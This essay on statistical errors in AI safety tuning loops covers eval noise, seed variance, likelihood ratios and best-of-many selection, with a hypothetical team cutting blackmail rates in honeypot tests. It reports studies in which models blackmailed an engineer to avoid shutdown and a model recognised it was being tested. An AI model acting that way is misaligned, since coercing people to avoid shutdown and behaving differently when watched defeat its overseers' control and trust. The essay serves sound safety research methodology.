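# Coincidental confirmation and after-the-fact explanation in AI safety research

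## The tuning loop and what counts as evidence in it

Coincidental confirmation is the mistake of treating an observation as support for a design choice when it would have been about as likely if the choice had made no difference. In AI safety research, most of these choices concern training, such as which documents to feed a language model, which behaviour to reward, and when to stop. In the tuning loop, researchers change one of these choices, measure how the model behaves, and use the result to choose the next change. They usually measure behaviour with an evaluation (eval), a fixed set of tasks or scenarios with a scoring rule.

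"Coincidental confirmation" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. A related established term is confirmation bias, which *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes as people's tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour their existing beliefs. The two often occur together, but a researcher with no favourite hypothesis can still mistake a coincidence for confirmation by never asking how often chance alone would have produced the same result.

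In a hypothetical case, a team wants its model to stop resorting to blackmail. It has 200 honeypot scenarios, which are staged situations that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. In these, the model works as a company's email agent and learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The current model blackmails in 30 of the 200 scenarios (15%). The team trains three new versions, each on a different mix of data, without much success. The fourth mix includes several thousand documents about honesty, and the resulting model blackmails in 20 of the 200 (10%). The team writes in its log that the honesty documents cut blackmail, and it builds the fifth mix around them.

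The numbers above are made up, but the situation is real. Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* study tested 16 models from several developers in simulated dilemmas, and Claude Opus 4 had a blackmail rate of 96% in one test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the company then reduced such rates. It first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, which lowered the average rate over three honeypot evals from 22% to 15%. It then generated the transcripts with extra instructions that drew out more ethical reasoning and removed those instructions before training. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues call "iterating through many variants of datasets" one of the most important elements of the work.

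### Where chance enters

In each round of the invented loop, the team changes the data mix and measures the share of 200 scenarios in which the model blackmails. Chance affects the result at four points. The random seed sets the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the training data, and changing only the seed changes the score. The model samples its outputs, so it may blackmail on one attempt and not on the next. The 200 scenarios are a sample of those the team could have written. The grader, usually another language model, has to classify each email as blackmail or not.

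Standard statistics covers part of this. Each scenario yields a 1 (blackmail) or a 0, and if the true rate is *p*, a single such result has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.15\times 0.85}{200}}\approx 0.025$$

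The 15% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing this figure beside every score because an eval is an experiment on a sample of questions. About 95% of repeat measurements would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, or roughly 10% to 20% here.

The new score also has a standard error, of 2.1 points. If the two scores came from separate samples, the 5-point difference between the versions would have a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.1²), or 3.3 points, and a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 13% of the time with no real difference. But both versions faced the same scenarios, and comparing them scenario by scenario removes some of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and proposed a rule of thumb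 that the standard error of such a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. Here that would be 2.5 points, which puts the team's result almost exactly at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

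All of this assumes that the 200 scenarios are independent, and honeypots often are not. The system card (technical report) for Claude Haiku 4.5, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, describes Anthropic's own suite as "many similar variants of three core scenarios". Related questions tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. At that ratio, the invented team's 2.5 points would become 7.5.

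With one output per scenario, the formula already accounts for random variation from sampling, but that variation can be large. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different labels on different tries, such as refusal on one and compliance on another. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, some requests' labels changed, partly because of the grader.

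How much variation a grader adds to scores seems to depend on the grader. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in grading models' scores was noise within the same question. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) regraded completions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and got identical scores 94% of the time, though its agreement with a second grading model was only moderate. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that, on a set of simulated therapy sessions, differences between graders accounted for at least ten times as much of the variance in scores as either the scenario or the generated output. Using the same grader for both versions cancels any constant leniency but not the grader's inconsistency.

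The standard error of an eval score does not account for variation between training seeds, because the formula describes one finished model. Schreiber and Goldstein studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models showed the effect on both seeds, and three showed it on only one. For those three, a researcher with a single run would have reported the effect or its absence depending on the seed.

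The most instructive case comes from outside safety. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw no gain in accuracy, took this for a fault in their data and built five more datasets to fix it. Then they trained one configuration three times with nothing changed but the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point spread was wider than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and the check overturned five conclusions they had already written down. (Three runs pin down the spread only loosely, as they say themselves: their estimate of its standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.)

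### When an observation supports a hypothesis

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false or if a rival hypothesis is true. Arbital's *Likelihood ratio* gives a murder-mystery example. If Professor Plum would have used a knife with probability 25% and Mrs. White with probability 5%, then a stabbing favours Plum by 5 to 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, James Hawthorne notes that the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not their absolute size.

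Suppose the blackmail team reads its transcripts and notices that the new model keeps mentioning honesty when it declines to blackmail. These remarks are not evidence that the documents lowered the blackmail rate, because a model trained on several thousand documents about honesty is likely to mention it even if they changed only its vocabulary and not its conduct. If the probability of such remarks is, say, 80% under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a team that started at even odds should still be at even odds, however many such transcripts it collects.

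The drop in the score is better evidence than that, but how much better depends on the noise the team allows for. One hypothesis is that the new mix lowers the true rate by 5 points, and another is that it changes nothing. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the observed 5-point drop is exp(5²/(2*s*²)) times as probable under the first. With *s* at 2.5 points, the paired standard error, the ratio is about 7, enough to move even odds to 88%. If the seed also shifts each trained model's rate with a standard deviation of 4 points, an invented figure close to the spread in the Greek experiment, *s* grows to √(2.5² + 4² + 4²), or about 6.2, because the comparison involves two models. The ratio then falls to 1.4, which moves even odds to only 58%. Both percentages overstate the evidence, because the team chose the 5-point effect size after seeing the data, and it is the one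 that fits the data best.

Hawthorne points out that the classical school of statistics, founded by Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, rejects the law of likelihood used here. A classical statistician would instead ask how often a drop this large would occur if the mix did nothing. Answering that requires the same honest estimate of the noise, so the disagreement matters little for the team.

Researchers most often leave out the second probability, the chance of getting the same result by luck. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) recalls the chimpanzee Washoe, who had learned some sign language and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as a sign of grammar, but nobody had worked out how often an animal that signs all day would produce an apt pair by luck. The paper argues that studies of scheming (a model's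 covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) have the same gap. Many of their results show only that models sometimes depart from perfect behaviour, and random variation in inputs and outputs would produce some departures by itself.

### Three claims in one log entry

"The honesty documents cut blackmail" combines three claims: that the blackmail score fell, that adding the documents caused the fall, and that it did so for the stated reason.

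The first claim is that one model blackmails less than the other. The counts (30, then 20) are not in dispute, but the gap might not appear again if the same two models were remeasured. More scenarios and more samples per scenario would settle that. They would not test the second claim, that the training mix made the difference, because a lucky seed could also produce a model that consistently blackmails less. To show that the mix was responsible, the team has to train several seeds with the honesty documents and several without, and hold everything else fixed.

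Even then the reason could be wrong. Perhaps any few thousand pages of calm prose, even about gardening, would have lowered the rate just as far. Or perhaps the new model words its threats more politely and the grader misses them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran a test of this kind on one of their own ideas. They picked the 15,607 training examples with the best-structured reasoning and expected them to beat a random selection by more than 2 points. The selected examples scored 69.5, and a random draw of the same size scored 69.0.

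Research on emergent misalignment provides examples from AI safety. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recast training data from advice to code and vice versa without changing the content, and misalignment rates dropped sharply. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data have strong effects. A researcher who had changed content and format together could have correctly concluded that the new data worked while misidentifying the reason.

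Kutasov and colleagues are more careful on this point than the invented team. They removed steps from one of their data pipelines, and the misalignment rate rose nineteenfold, to 19%, without the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. That is good evidence that the step matters. They say they remain uncertain about another ingredient, fictional stories written to model good psychological health, because any stories that portray AI as kind and ethical might be enough.

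Statisticians separate exploratory work, which searches data for hypotheses, from confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance on data that did not suggest it. Larsen, for example, presents a search for the features of unstable prompts as a source of hypotheses rather than a test of them. A tuning loop is exploratory by design, which is fine. It is a problem to use its output as confirmatory evidence in a paper or release decision, especially if the team has kept the best of many runs or chosen its analysis after seeing the results.

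### Why safety work is exposed

Any field that tunes by trial and error runs these risks. Safety research has less to protect it than most.

The behaviour the team wants to reduce is rare, or becomes rare as the work succeeds. Suppose the team gets its rate down to 2% and then tries to halve it. On 200 scenarios, that would be an expected drop from four cases to two. To detect it reliably (90% power at the 5% level, without pairing), the team would need about 3,100 scenarios per version. Even a perfect score on 200 scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, by the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3/*n* when there are zero cases in *n* independent trials.

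The evals are also proxies for how a model behaves outside staged scenarios about affairs and shutdowns, and a model may detect the staging. Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that Anthropic chose not to report its full honeypot results, saying it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. Summerfield and colleagues add that scenario writers often remove the innocent ways of reaching the goal, which makes it hard to use a blackmail rate to predict behaviour outside the scenario.

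Few teams repeat a large training run, because the repeat costs as much as the original. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores across runs that differ only in their seed, but sets the measure aside as too expensive at large scale. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses only one seed for each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset because computing power was limited, and acknowledges that its error estimates therefore omit the variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per version to confirm their largest effect and about 40 to confirm one half that size, but both were beyond their budget.

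Researchers often never learn whether their conclusions were right, whereas a weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day. After the blackmail team releases its model, it gets no count of real blackmail attempts to compare with the 10%, partly because the situations are so unusual and partly because a competent attempt might never be discovered. If the honesty documents did nothing, the team may keep including them for years. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on their honeypots, but they say this result applies to their current set of evals and guarantees nothing about situations the set does not cover.

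## Why unrelated coincidences look like confirmation

In the week after the fourth mix, the blackmail team notices three more things. In one transcript, the new model declines to threaten the engineer and writes "I would rather lose than win dishonestly", a sentence that appears almost word for word in the honesty documents. Another laboratory announces that it has started adding documents about honesty to its own training data. The model's score on a coding benchmark, which nobody was trying to change, rises by two points. Nobody on the team would call any of these proof, but together they feel like a pattern, and the team becomes more confident that the honesty documents reduce blackmail.

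How much more confident the team should be depends on how likely each observation would have been if the documents had no effect, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. This probability is hard to estimate because the team didn't set out to look for these three things and would have been just as struck by many others.

### Many chances for a match

In *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989), the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller describe a "law of truly large numbers": given enough opportunities, even very improbable things happen. One of their examples, which Singal quotes in *Coincidences* (2004), is a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice. The press put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is correct for a particular person who buys one ticket in each of two particular lotteries. But a double win by anyone would have made the news, and millions of people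 buy tickets every week. Diaconis and Mosteller cite a calculation that a double winner somewhere in the United States was more likely than not within seven years.

Birthdays show the same difference between a specific match and any match. In a lecture hall of 85 people, the chance that somebody shares your birthday is about 21%, according to the course notes *Lecture 5*. The chance that at least two people in the hall share a birthday is over 99.99%. Matches are even more likely if near misses count. It takes 23 people to make a shared birthday more likely than not, but only seven to make it more likely than not that two birthdays fall within a week of each other. The team was also accepting near misses, since its sentence matched "almost word for word".

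Now suppose the team's transcripts have 60 features that somebody might notice: the model mentions honesty, warns the engineer, apologises, reads the emails in a different order, and so on. Suppose also that each feature has a 5% chance of seeming to fit the team's theory when the documents have in fact done nothing. If the features are independent, the probability of at least one match is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{60}\approx 0.95$$

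On average there will be three matches, and the chance of two or more is about 81%. The team would have to find seven for the total to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. Real features are not independent, since a model that mentions honesty probably also apologises more. This lowers the chance of finding any match, but it also makes matches cluster, so three may be little stronger evidence than one.

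The same sentence in a transcript can therefore be strong or weak evidence for a theory, depending on whether the team named the matching feature beforehand. Suppose one particular feature has a 60% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 5% chance of appearing by luck. If the team wrote that feature down before reading the transcripts and then found it, the likelihood ratio is 12. If the theory predicted no particular feature and the team can report only that at least one of the 60 fitted, the ratio is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, because a match of that kind has about a 95% chance of appearing by luck and no theory can raise that chance above 100%.

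Memory makes this worse. Diaconis and Mosteller point out that people remember notable events and forget ordinary ones, so coincidences seem to happen more often than expected. The team's log records the transcript with the familiar sentence but not the 57 or so features that matched nothing, so nobody reading it later could work out how many chances for a match there had been.

### When a coincidence is a clue

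Ignoring coincidences altogether would be a mistake. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, begin with two examples from London. In 1854 cholera killed more than 500 people in a fortnight, most of them in a small part of Soho. The physician John Snow, who already doubted that bad air spread the disease, found that the victims' homes clustered around a water pump on Broad Street, which strengthened his case that cholera came from infected water. Towards the end of the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were also falling in clusters. After the war R. D. Clarke divided a large area of south London into small squares and counted how many of the area's 537 bombs had fallen in each. The counts fitted the Poisson distribution, as they would if the bombs had fallen at random.

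Both clusters seemed meaningful to people, but only one was. Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that an event is not a coincidence just because it is improbable. Ten heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 1,024, but so does every other particular sequence of ten tosses, and most of them surprise nobody. Ten heads stands out because it would be far more probable with a trick coin. They define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the currently favoured causal theory, but not necessarily enough to overcome the alternative's low prior probability.

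Suppose one coin in a thousand always lands heads and the rest are fair. Five heads in a row are 32 times as probable with a trick coin as with a fair one, which raises the probability of a trick coin from 0.1% to about 3%. Most people would call that run luck. Ten heads in a row raise the probability to about 51%. The two runs are the same kind of evidence and differ only in strength.

On this account, a coincidence is real evidence, and noticing one can lead to a discovery. Griffiths and Tenenbaum mention Ignaz Semmelweis, whose theory of contagion may have depended on noticing that a doctor injured during an autopsy had the same symptoms as the patients on his ward. A later study, *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning*, similarly treats the sense of coincidence as a sign that an unknown cause may be at work. One can then check whether chance is enough to explain the coincidence, as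 Clarke did, by calculating what chance alone would produce and comparing that with what was observed.

The two-point rise in the team's coding score is an example. Honesty documents could conceivably make a model program more carefully. If the odds of that were 1 to 50 before the result, and the rise is, generously, five times more likely if the idea is true than if it is false, the odds become 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. That may justify another training run, but not a log entry saying that honesty training improves coding.

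Griffiths and Tenenbaum's experiments suggest that people judge the strength of a coincidence quite accurately but overestimate how plausible the new cause was beforehand. If that is right, intuition is a poor guide in a tuning loop. A Londoner who hears that a psychic predicted the lottery has a strong prior against psychics, which makes them doubt the explanation, but the blackmail team added the honesty documents because it expected them to work. When a result fits expectations, nobody experiences it as a coincidence, so nobody asks how often it would have happened anyway.

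### Whatever came before the good result

B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) is the best-known demonstration of learning from coincidence. Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly on the count. One bird turned anticlockwise around the cage two or three times between meals, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies from side to side.

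Skinner proposed that each bird happened to be doing something when the food appeared and so tended to do it again. This made it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery, which strengthened the habit. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. After Skinner switched off the clock, one bird that had acquired a sideways hop hopped more than 10,000 times before it more or less stopped. When he extinguished the hop a second time and restarted the clock, the bird took up a different habit, walking around the cage, and the hop never came back, as one would expect if it had been an accident.

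Skinner's pigeon result is less secure than its fame suggests, so comparisons with researchers who keep whatever preceded a good score need caution, as do the parallels Skinner himself drew with card players' rituals. In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure and recorded the birds' behaviour more closely. Four pigeons received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging eight, while an observer pressed buttons to record each behaviour and its timing. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning or flapping their wings, which Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities. As the next delivery approached, they settled into a terminal response. This eventually became pecking at the wall around the food opening for all four birds, except for one bird on one schedule.

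The way the pecking developed is a problem for Skinner's account. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, and food followed this behaviour more often than any other. If accidental reward strengthened whatever came just before it, that habit should have persisted. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, without having pecked in any earlier session. Staddon and Simmelhag proposed instead that hungry pigeons come to perform food-related behaviour when food is due, although they conceded that this did not cover every case. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, calls the result a direct contradiction of Skinner's explanation.

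Skinner did not accept this. In chapter 11 of *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he was "quite sure" of his original observation and had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration. But the dispute was mainly about why the birds acquired rituals, and repeating the demonstration could not settle that. The rituals are the standard example of mistaking coincidence for cause, but their cause went more than twenty years without close study. Staddon and Simmelhag say that the effect's reliability and the plausibility of Skinner's interpretation had helped to stifle further study.

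The blackmail team can fall into Skinner's loop even if his pigeons did not, because the loop doesn't depend on any theory of conditioning. The team credits the honesty documents with the fall to 10%, so it includes them in the fifth, sixth and seventh mixes. Suppose the documents have no effect and the score varies at random. About half the later versions will still do better than the one before, and all of those will have been trained with the documents. When a version does worse, the team can blame whatever else it changed that time. After ten rounds, the log will show several successes with the documents and none without them, since nobody has trained a version without them. Leaving the documents out of a randomly chosen half of the runs would break the loop.

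### Testing where success is expected

People also produce a series of confirmations by choosing which cases to test. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and Wason told them after each set whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they were highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", and six students got it right on their first announcement.

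One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four fitted, so she announced that the rule was to keep adding two. She could not have discovered her mistake from these tests, because any set that goes up by twos also fits Wason's rule that the numbers must increase. A set such as 6, 4, 2 would not have helped either, because it breaks both rules. She needed a set that broke her rule but fitted Wason's, such as 1, 17, 23, which one of the successful students tried. The six students who were right first time tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong.

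In more than half of the cases where Wason told a student that their rule was wrong, the next set the student tried still fitted that rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. Wason compared this to magic, in which people can always blame a failed spell on some slip in its wording.

The team is in a similar position. Suppose it writes three more sets of honesty documents (as letters, as dialogues and as essays) and blackmail falls each time. These results look like three confirmations. But if any calm prose lowers the rate, including the gardening pages from the earlier example, all three sets would have lowered it regardless of what they said about honesty. The team could check this by testing the gardening pages, just as trying 1, 17, 23 tests the guessed number rule.

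*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) distinguishes testing a case where you expect failure from running the test most likely to refute you. The usual advice, to try to prove yourself wrong by testing cases where you expect failure, conflates the two. They coincide in the task Wason built, but elsewhere they can differ, and testing cases where you expect the effect, which Klayman and Ha call the positive test strategy, is often the better way to find out that you are wrong.

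To see why, imagine 1,000 possible additions to the team's training data, of which 100 really do lower blackmail. The team's rule is that documents about honesty work, and 100 of the additions are about honesty. The rule is imperfect: 80 of these work and 20 do not, and another 20 that work are about something else. If the team tests an honesty addition, it has a 20% chance of finding an error in its rule. If it tests one of the other 900, the chance is 20 in 900, or about 2%. Klayman and Ha prove the general result. Let *t* be the share of cases that have the effect, and suppose the hypothesis picks out a share of about the same size. Then

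$$\frac{P(\text{no effect}\mid\text{effect predicted})}{P(\text{effect}\mid\text{no effect predicted})}\approx\frac{1-t}{t}$$

When the effect occurs in 10% of cases (*t* = 10%), a positive test is nine times as likely as a negative test to expose an error. This advantage holds when the effect occurs in fewer than half of cases and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the effect does. They argue that most real inquiries meet these conditions, from searching for planets to diagnosing schizophrenia.

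The strategy fails when the hypothesis is too narrow. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 additions lower blackmail, including all 100 about honesty. Further tests of honesty documents cannot expose the error, while testing a random addition on any other subject has a 67% chance of exposing it. The team cannot know in advance whether it is in this situation, but it has reason to suspect so if its scores fall easily, or if its documents have much in common besides their subject, such as length, tone and the care that went into writing them.

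Klayman and Ha describe other mistakes relevant to a tuning loop, such as asking questions that get the same answer whichever hypothesis is true. In studies of personality judgment, participants who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party, which introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way. Searching the new model's refusals for signs of honesty has the same flaw.

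Cost is another reason coincidences look like confirmation. A team that pays for every training run is reluctant to spend one on data it doesn't expect to help, such as text about gardening, so it rarely learns whether that data would have worked just as well. Similarly, a university that admits only the applicants it believes in can discover its bad admissions but hardly ever its bad rejections. Testing only promising ideas is a reasonable way to get a good model soon, but it doesn't show much about why the model is good.

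When results are noisy, one bad run no longer refutes a hypothesis, and one good run can provide some evidence for it. Klayman and Ha find that it is still best to choose the test most likely to contradict the hypothesis, but only after subtracting from that likelihood the error rate that even the best possible rule would have.

In an experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, participants did much better on Wason's task when the experimenter sorted sets of numbers into two named classes, DAX and MED, instead of saying whether they fit a rule. Participants still tested sets they expected to fit, but they now did this for two rules, so they ended up testing sets outside their first rule. The blackmail team could do something similar by naming the rival idea, say "any calm prose", and asking what would be a good example of it.

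### Three coincidences and what would have settled them

The sentence that echoed the training data, like the model's other mentions of honesty, was likely to appear even if the documents changed only the model's vocabulary. The team could search for it in the 20 transcripts in which the model did blackmail. If it appears in a quarter of those and a quarter of the 180 others, it has nothing to do with declining. If it appears only when the model declines, that is more interesting but still ambiguous, because the sentence may be a result of declining rather than a cause. A better experiment would insert the sentence into documents about gardening, delete it from the documents about honesty, and train several models on each set. If blackmail fell only in the models trained on the honesty documents, the drop would be due to the documents' content, not the sentence.

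The other laboratory's announcement would be independent confirmation only if that laboratory had based its decision on its own evidence. Laboratories read the same papers and hire each other's staff. Anthropic's published account of reducing blackmail with ethical training data gives all of them a reason to try something similar, whether or not honesty documents work. If the chance of such an announcement was 40% with useful documents and 30% with useless ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which makes the announcement weak evidence that the documents work. These figures are invented, but a much wider gap would be hard to defend. The team needs the other laboratory's data from several models trained with the documents and several trained without them, all tested on scenarios that the blackmail team did not write. It would also help to know how many laboratories tried honesty documents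 and dropped them without announcing it.

The rise in the coding score is less surprising if the team tracks many scores. If it tracks 40 unrelated benchmarks and each has a 2.5% chance of an upward jump large enough to look significant, the chance of at least one such jump is about 64%, assuming independence. Something else may also have changed that week, such as the grader or the software that runs the tests. Rescoring the old model under the current set-up would check for that and requires no training. If the old model's score has also risen by two points, the documents did not cause the rise. If it has not, the rise could still come from the new model's seed. Even a real improvement in coding would not help answer the blackmail question, unless the team had used its theory to predict the improvement before anyone saw the score.

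## Picking the best of many noisy runs

The honesty mix was the fourth the blackmail team tried, and it caught the team's attention because its score was the lowest so far. A low score is less surprising when it is the lowest of four. A mix that has no effect, with a true blackmail rate of 15%, has about a 2.6% chance of producing blackmail in 20 or fewer of 200 scenarios. The chance that at least one of four such mixes does so is about 10%. If the team tries 20 such mixes, the chance is about 41%.

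### How far ahead the luckiest variant gets

Suppose *N* variants are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve with standard error *σ*. On average, the best score beats the true value by *σ* times the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution:

$$E[M_N]=N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

Here *φ*(*x*) is the density of one draw at *x*, and Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) is the probability that the other *N*−1 draws all fall below *x*. The factor *N* is there because any of the draws could be the highest.

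The integral has to be computed numerically, so people often use an approximation. The chance that a single draw exceeds *z* falls roughly as exp(−*z*²/2), so out of *N* draws, about *N* exp(−*z*²/2) should exceed *z*. The highest draw should be near the point where this expected count is one, which gives *z* = √(2 ln *N*).

This runs high, because the true chance of exceeding *z* is smaller than exp(−*z*²/2). DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compare the two for *N* = 50, where the approximation gives 2.80 and the exact value is 2.25. They urge people to stop using it unless *N* is "fantastically large". For the blackmail team, with a true rate of 15% and a standard error of 2.5 points, the figures are:

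| Useless variants tried | Exact factor | √(2 ln *N*) | Average score of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 13.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 12.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 11.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 10.3% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 9.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 8.7% |

So the best of 20 useless variants shows roughly 10% instead of 15%, which is the entire drop that the team credited to honesty. Trying more variants keeps increasing this apparent gain, though slowly after the first few.

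The table assumes independent errors, but the team's variants share some noise because they all face the same 200 scenarios. This shared noise doesn't put any variant ahead. If Wang's proposed rule of thumb for paired differences holds, about half the variance is shared, and the best of 20 leads by 3.3 points instead of 4.7. Differences between training seeds increase the lead. If the seed shifts each model's true rate with a standard deviation of 4 points, the invented figure used earlier, the lead grows to 8.2 points and the best useless variant has a measured rate of about 7%.

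Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this kind of gain on 1,965 tabular datasets. Roth trained random forests, models whose training involves chance, with up to 100 seeds and compared the best AUC with the average. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing gets, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best of five seeds beat the average by 0.012, the best of ten by 0.016 and the best of 100 by 0.026. In theory the lead should grow by a factor of 2.16 between five seeds and 100, and it grew by a factor of about 2.2. Logistic regression, which gives the same result whatever the seed, showed no gain.

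The size of the effect is less certain than its shape. A separate experiment by Roth put the best of ten seeds at 0.045, nearly three times as much. The gain fell to 0.007 or less with 5,000 rows or more, as one would expect when larger samples make scores more stable, although Roth used a different group of datasets at those sizes. Roth also found the same bias of 0.013 whether a screen covered one algorithm, five or eleven, and attributes the lack of growth to the algorithms making much the same errors. (A screen of one involves no choice, so the 0.013 itself must have some other source.)

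Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models on which visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that favoured companies were allowed to publish just the score they liked best. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. At that precision, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points above their average. The researchers could not measure how much Meta gained because they had no access to the scores of its private variants.

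### What a fresh rerun does

Suppose the team takes the best of its 20 useless variants and tests it on 200 new scenarios. The variant came first by luck, which doesn't carry over to the new scenarios, so on average it scores 15%. This is regression to the mean, in which the measurement after an extreme one tends to be closer to the average.

Real improvements shrink on a rerun too. If the variants' true rates vary with standard deviation *τ* and the measurement noise has standard deviation *σ*, the share of the winner's lead that survives is, on average,

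$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

When real differences between runs and random noise contribute equally to the variance in scores, the best run keeps, on average, half its lead over the mean when it is repeated. A team whose 5-point gain falls to 2.5 points on a rerun has not necessarily done anything wrong and may still have a better model.

Retesting the same model can give a different result from retraining on the same mix. In the case with seed noise, the best of 20 useless mixes shows about 7%. If the team tests that model on new scenarios, it will get about 8% on average, because most of the lead came from a lucky seed, whose effects stay in the model. The team would probably call this a successful replication. If it trains a new model on the same mix with a new seed, it will get 15% on average. Testing the same model again may be enough for a release decision, but not to support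 the log entry's claim about the documents.

The two checks also need different resources. To reliably tell a true rate of 10% from one of 15% (90% power at the 5% level), the team needs about 920 new scenarios for each of two models, or about half that with pairing. For training runs, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that 80% power takes about 16/*d*² runs of each method, where *d* is the improvement divided by the standard deviation between runs. To detect a 5-point improvement, the team would need about 12 runs with the documents and 12 without. Even with unlimited scenarios, it would still need 10 of each, because the seeds cause most of the noise. If the true improvement were 2.5 points, it would need about 49 of each.

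### A simulation of seed selection

Bao and Bindschaedler also simulated what happens when a researcher picks seeds. They study differentially private machine learning, which adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any one training example. The noise makes results vary more between runs. They fine-tuned an image classifier with 500 different seeds at each of several privacy levels, and 500 times without differential privacy.

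They then invented a "proposed method" that was identical to the baseline. For the proposed method, they drew ten of the 500 runs at random and kept the best three. For the baseline, they drew three at random. They repeated this 1,000 times at each privacy level and counted how often the proposed method appeared to win. A common informal rule counts a win when the two averages differ by more than the sum of their standard deviations. By that rule, the proposed method won 34.5% to 40.2% of the time. A paired t-test was stricter but still showed a significant difference 14.1% to 19.1% of the time. With randomly chosen seeds, they would expect 5%.

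The informal rule does badly partly because it relies on the average and spread of the runs, and selection affects both. The best three of ten runs average about 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, and they also lie close together, which makes the method look unusually consistent.

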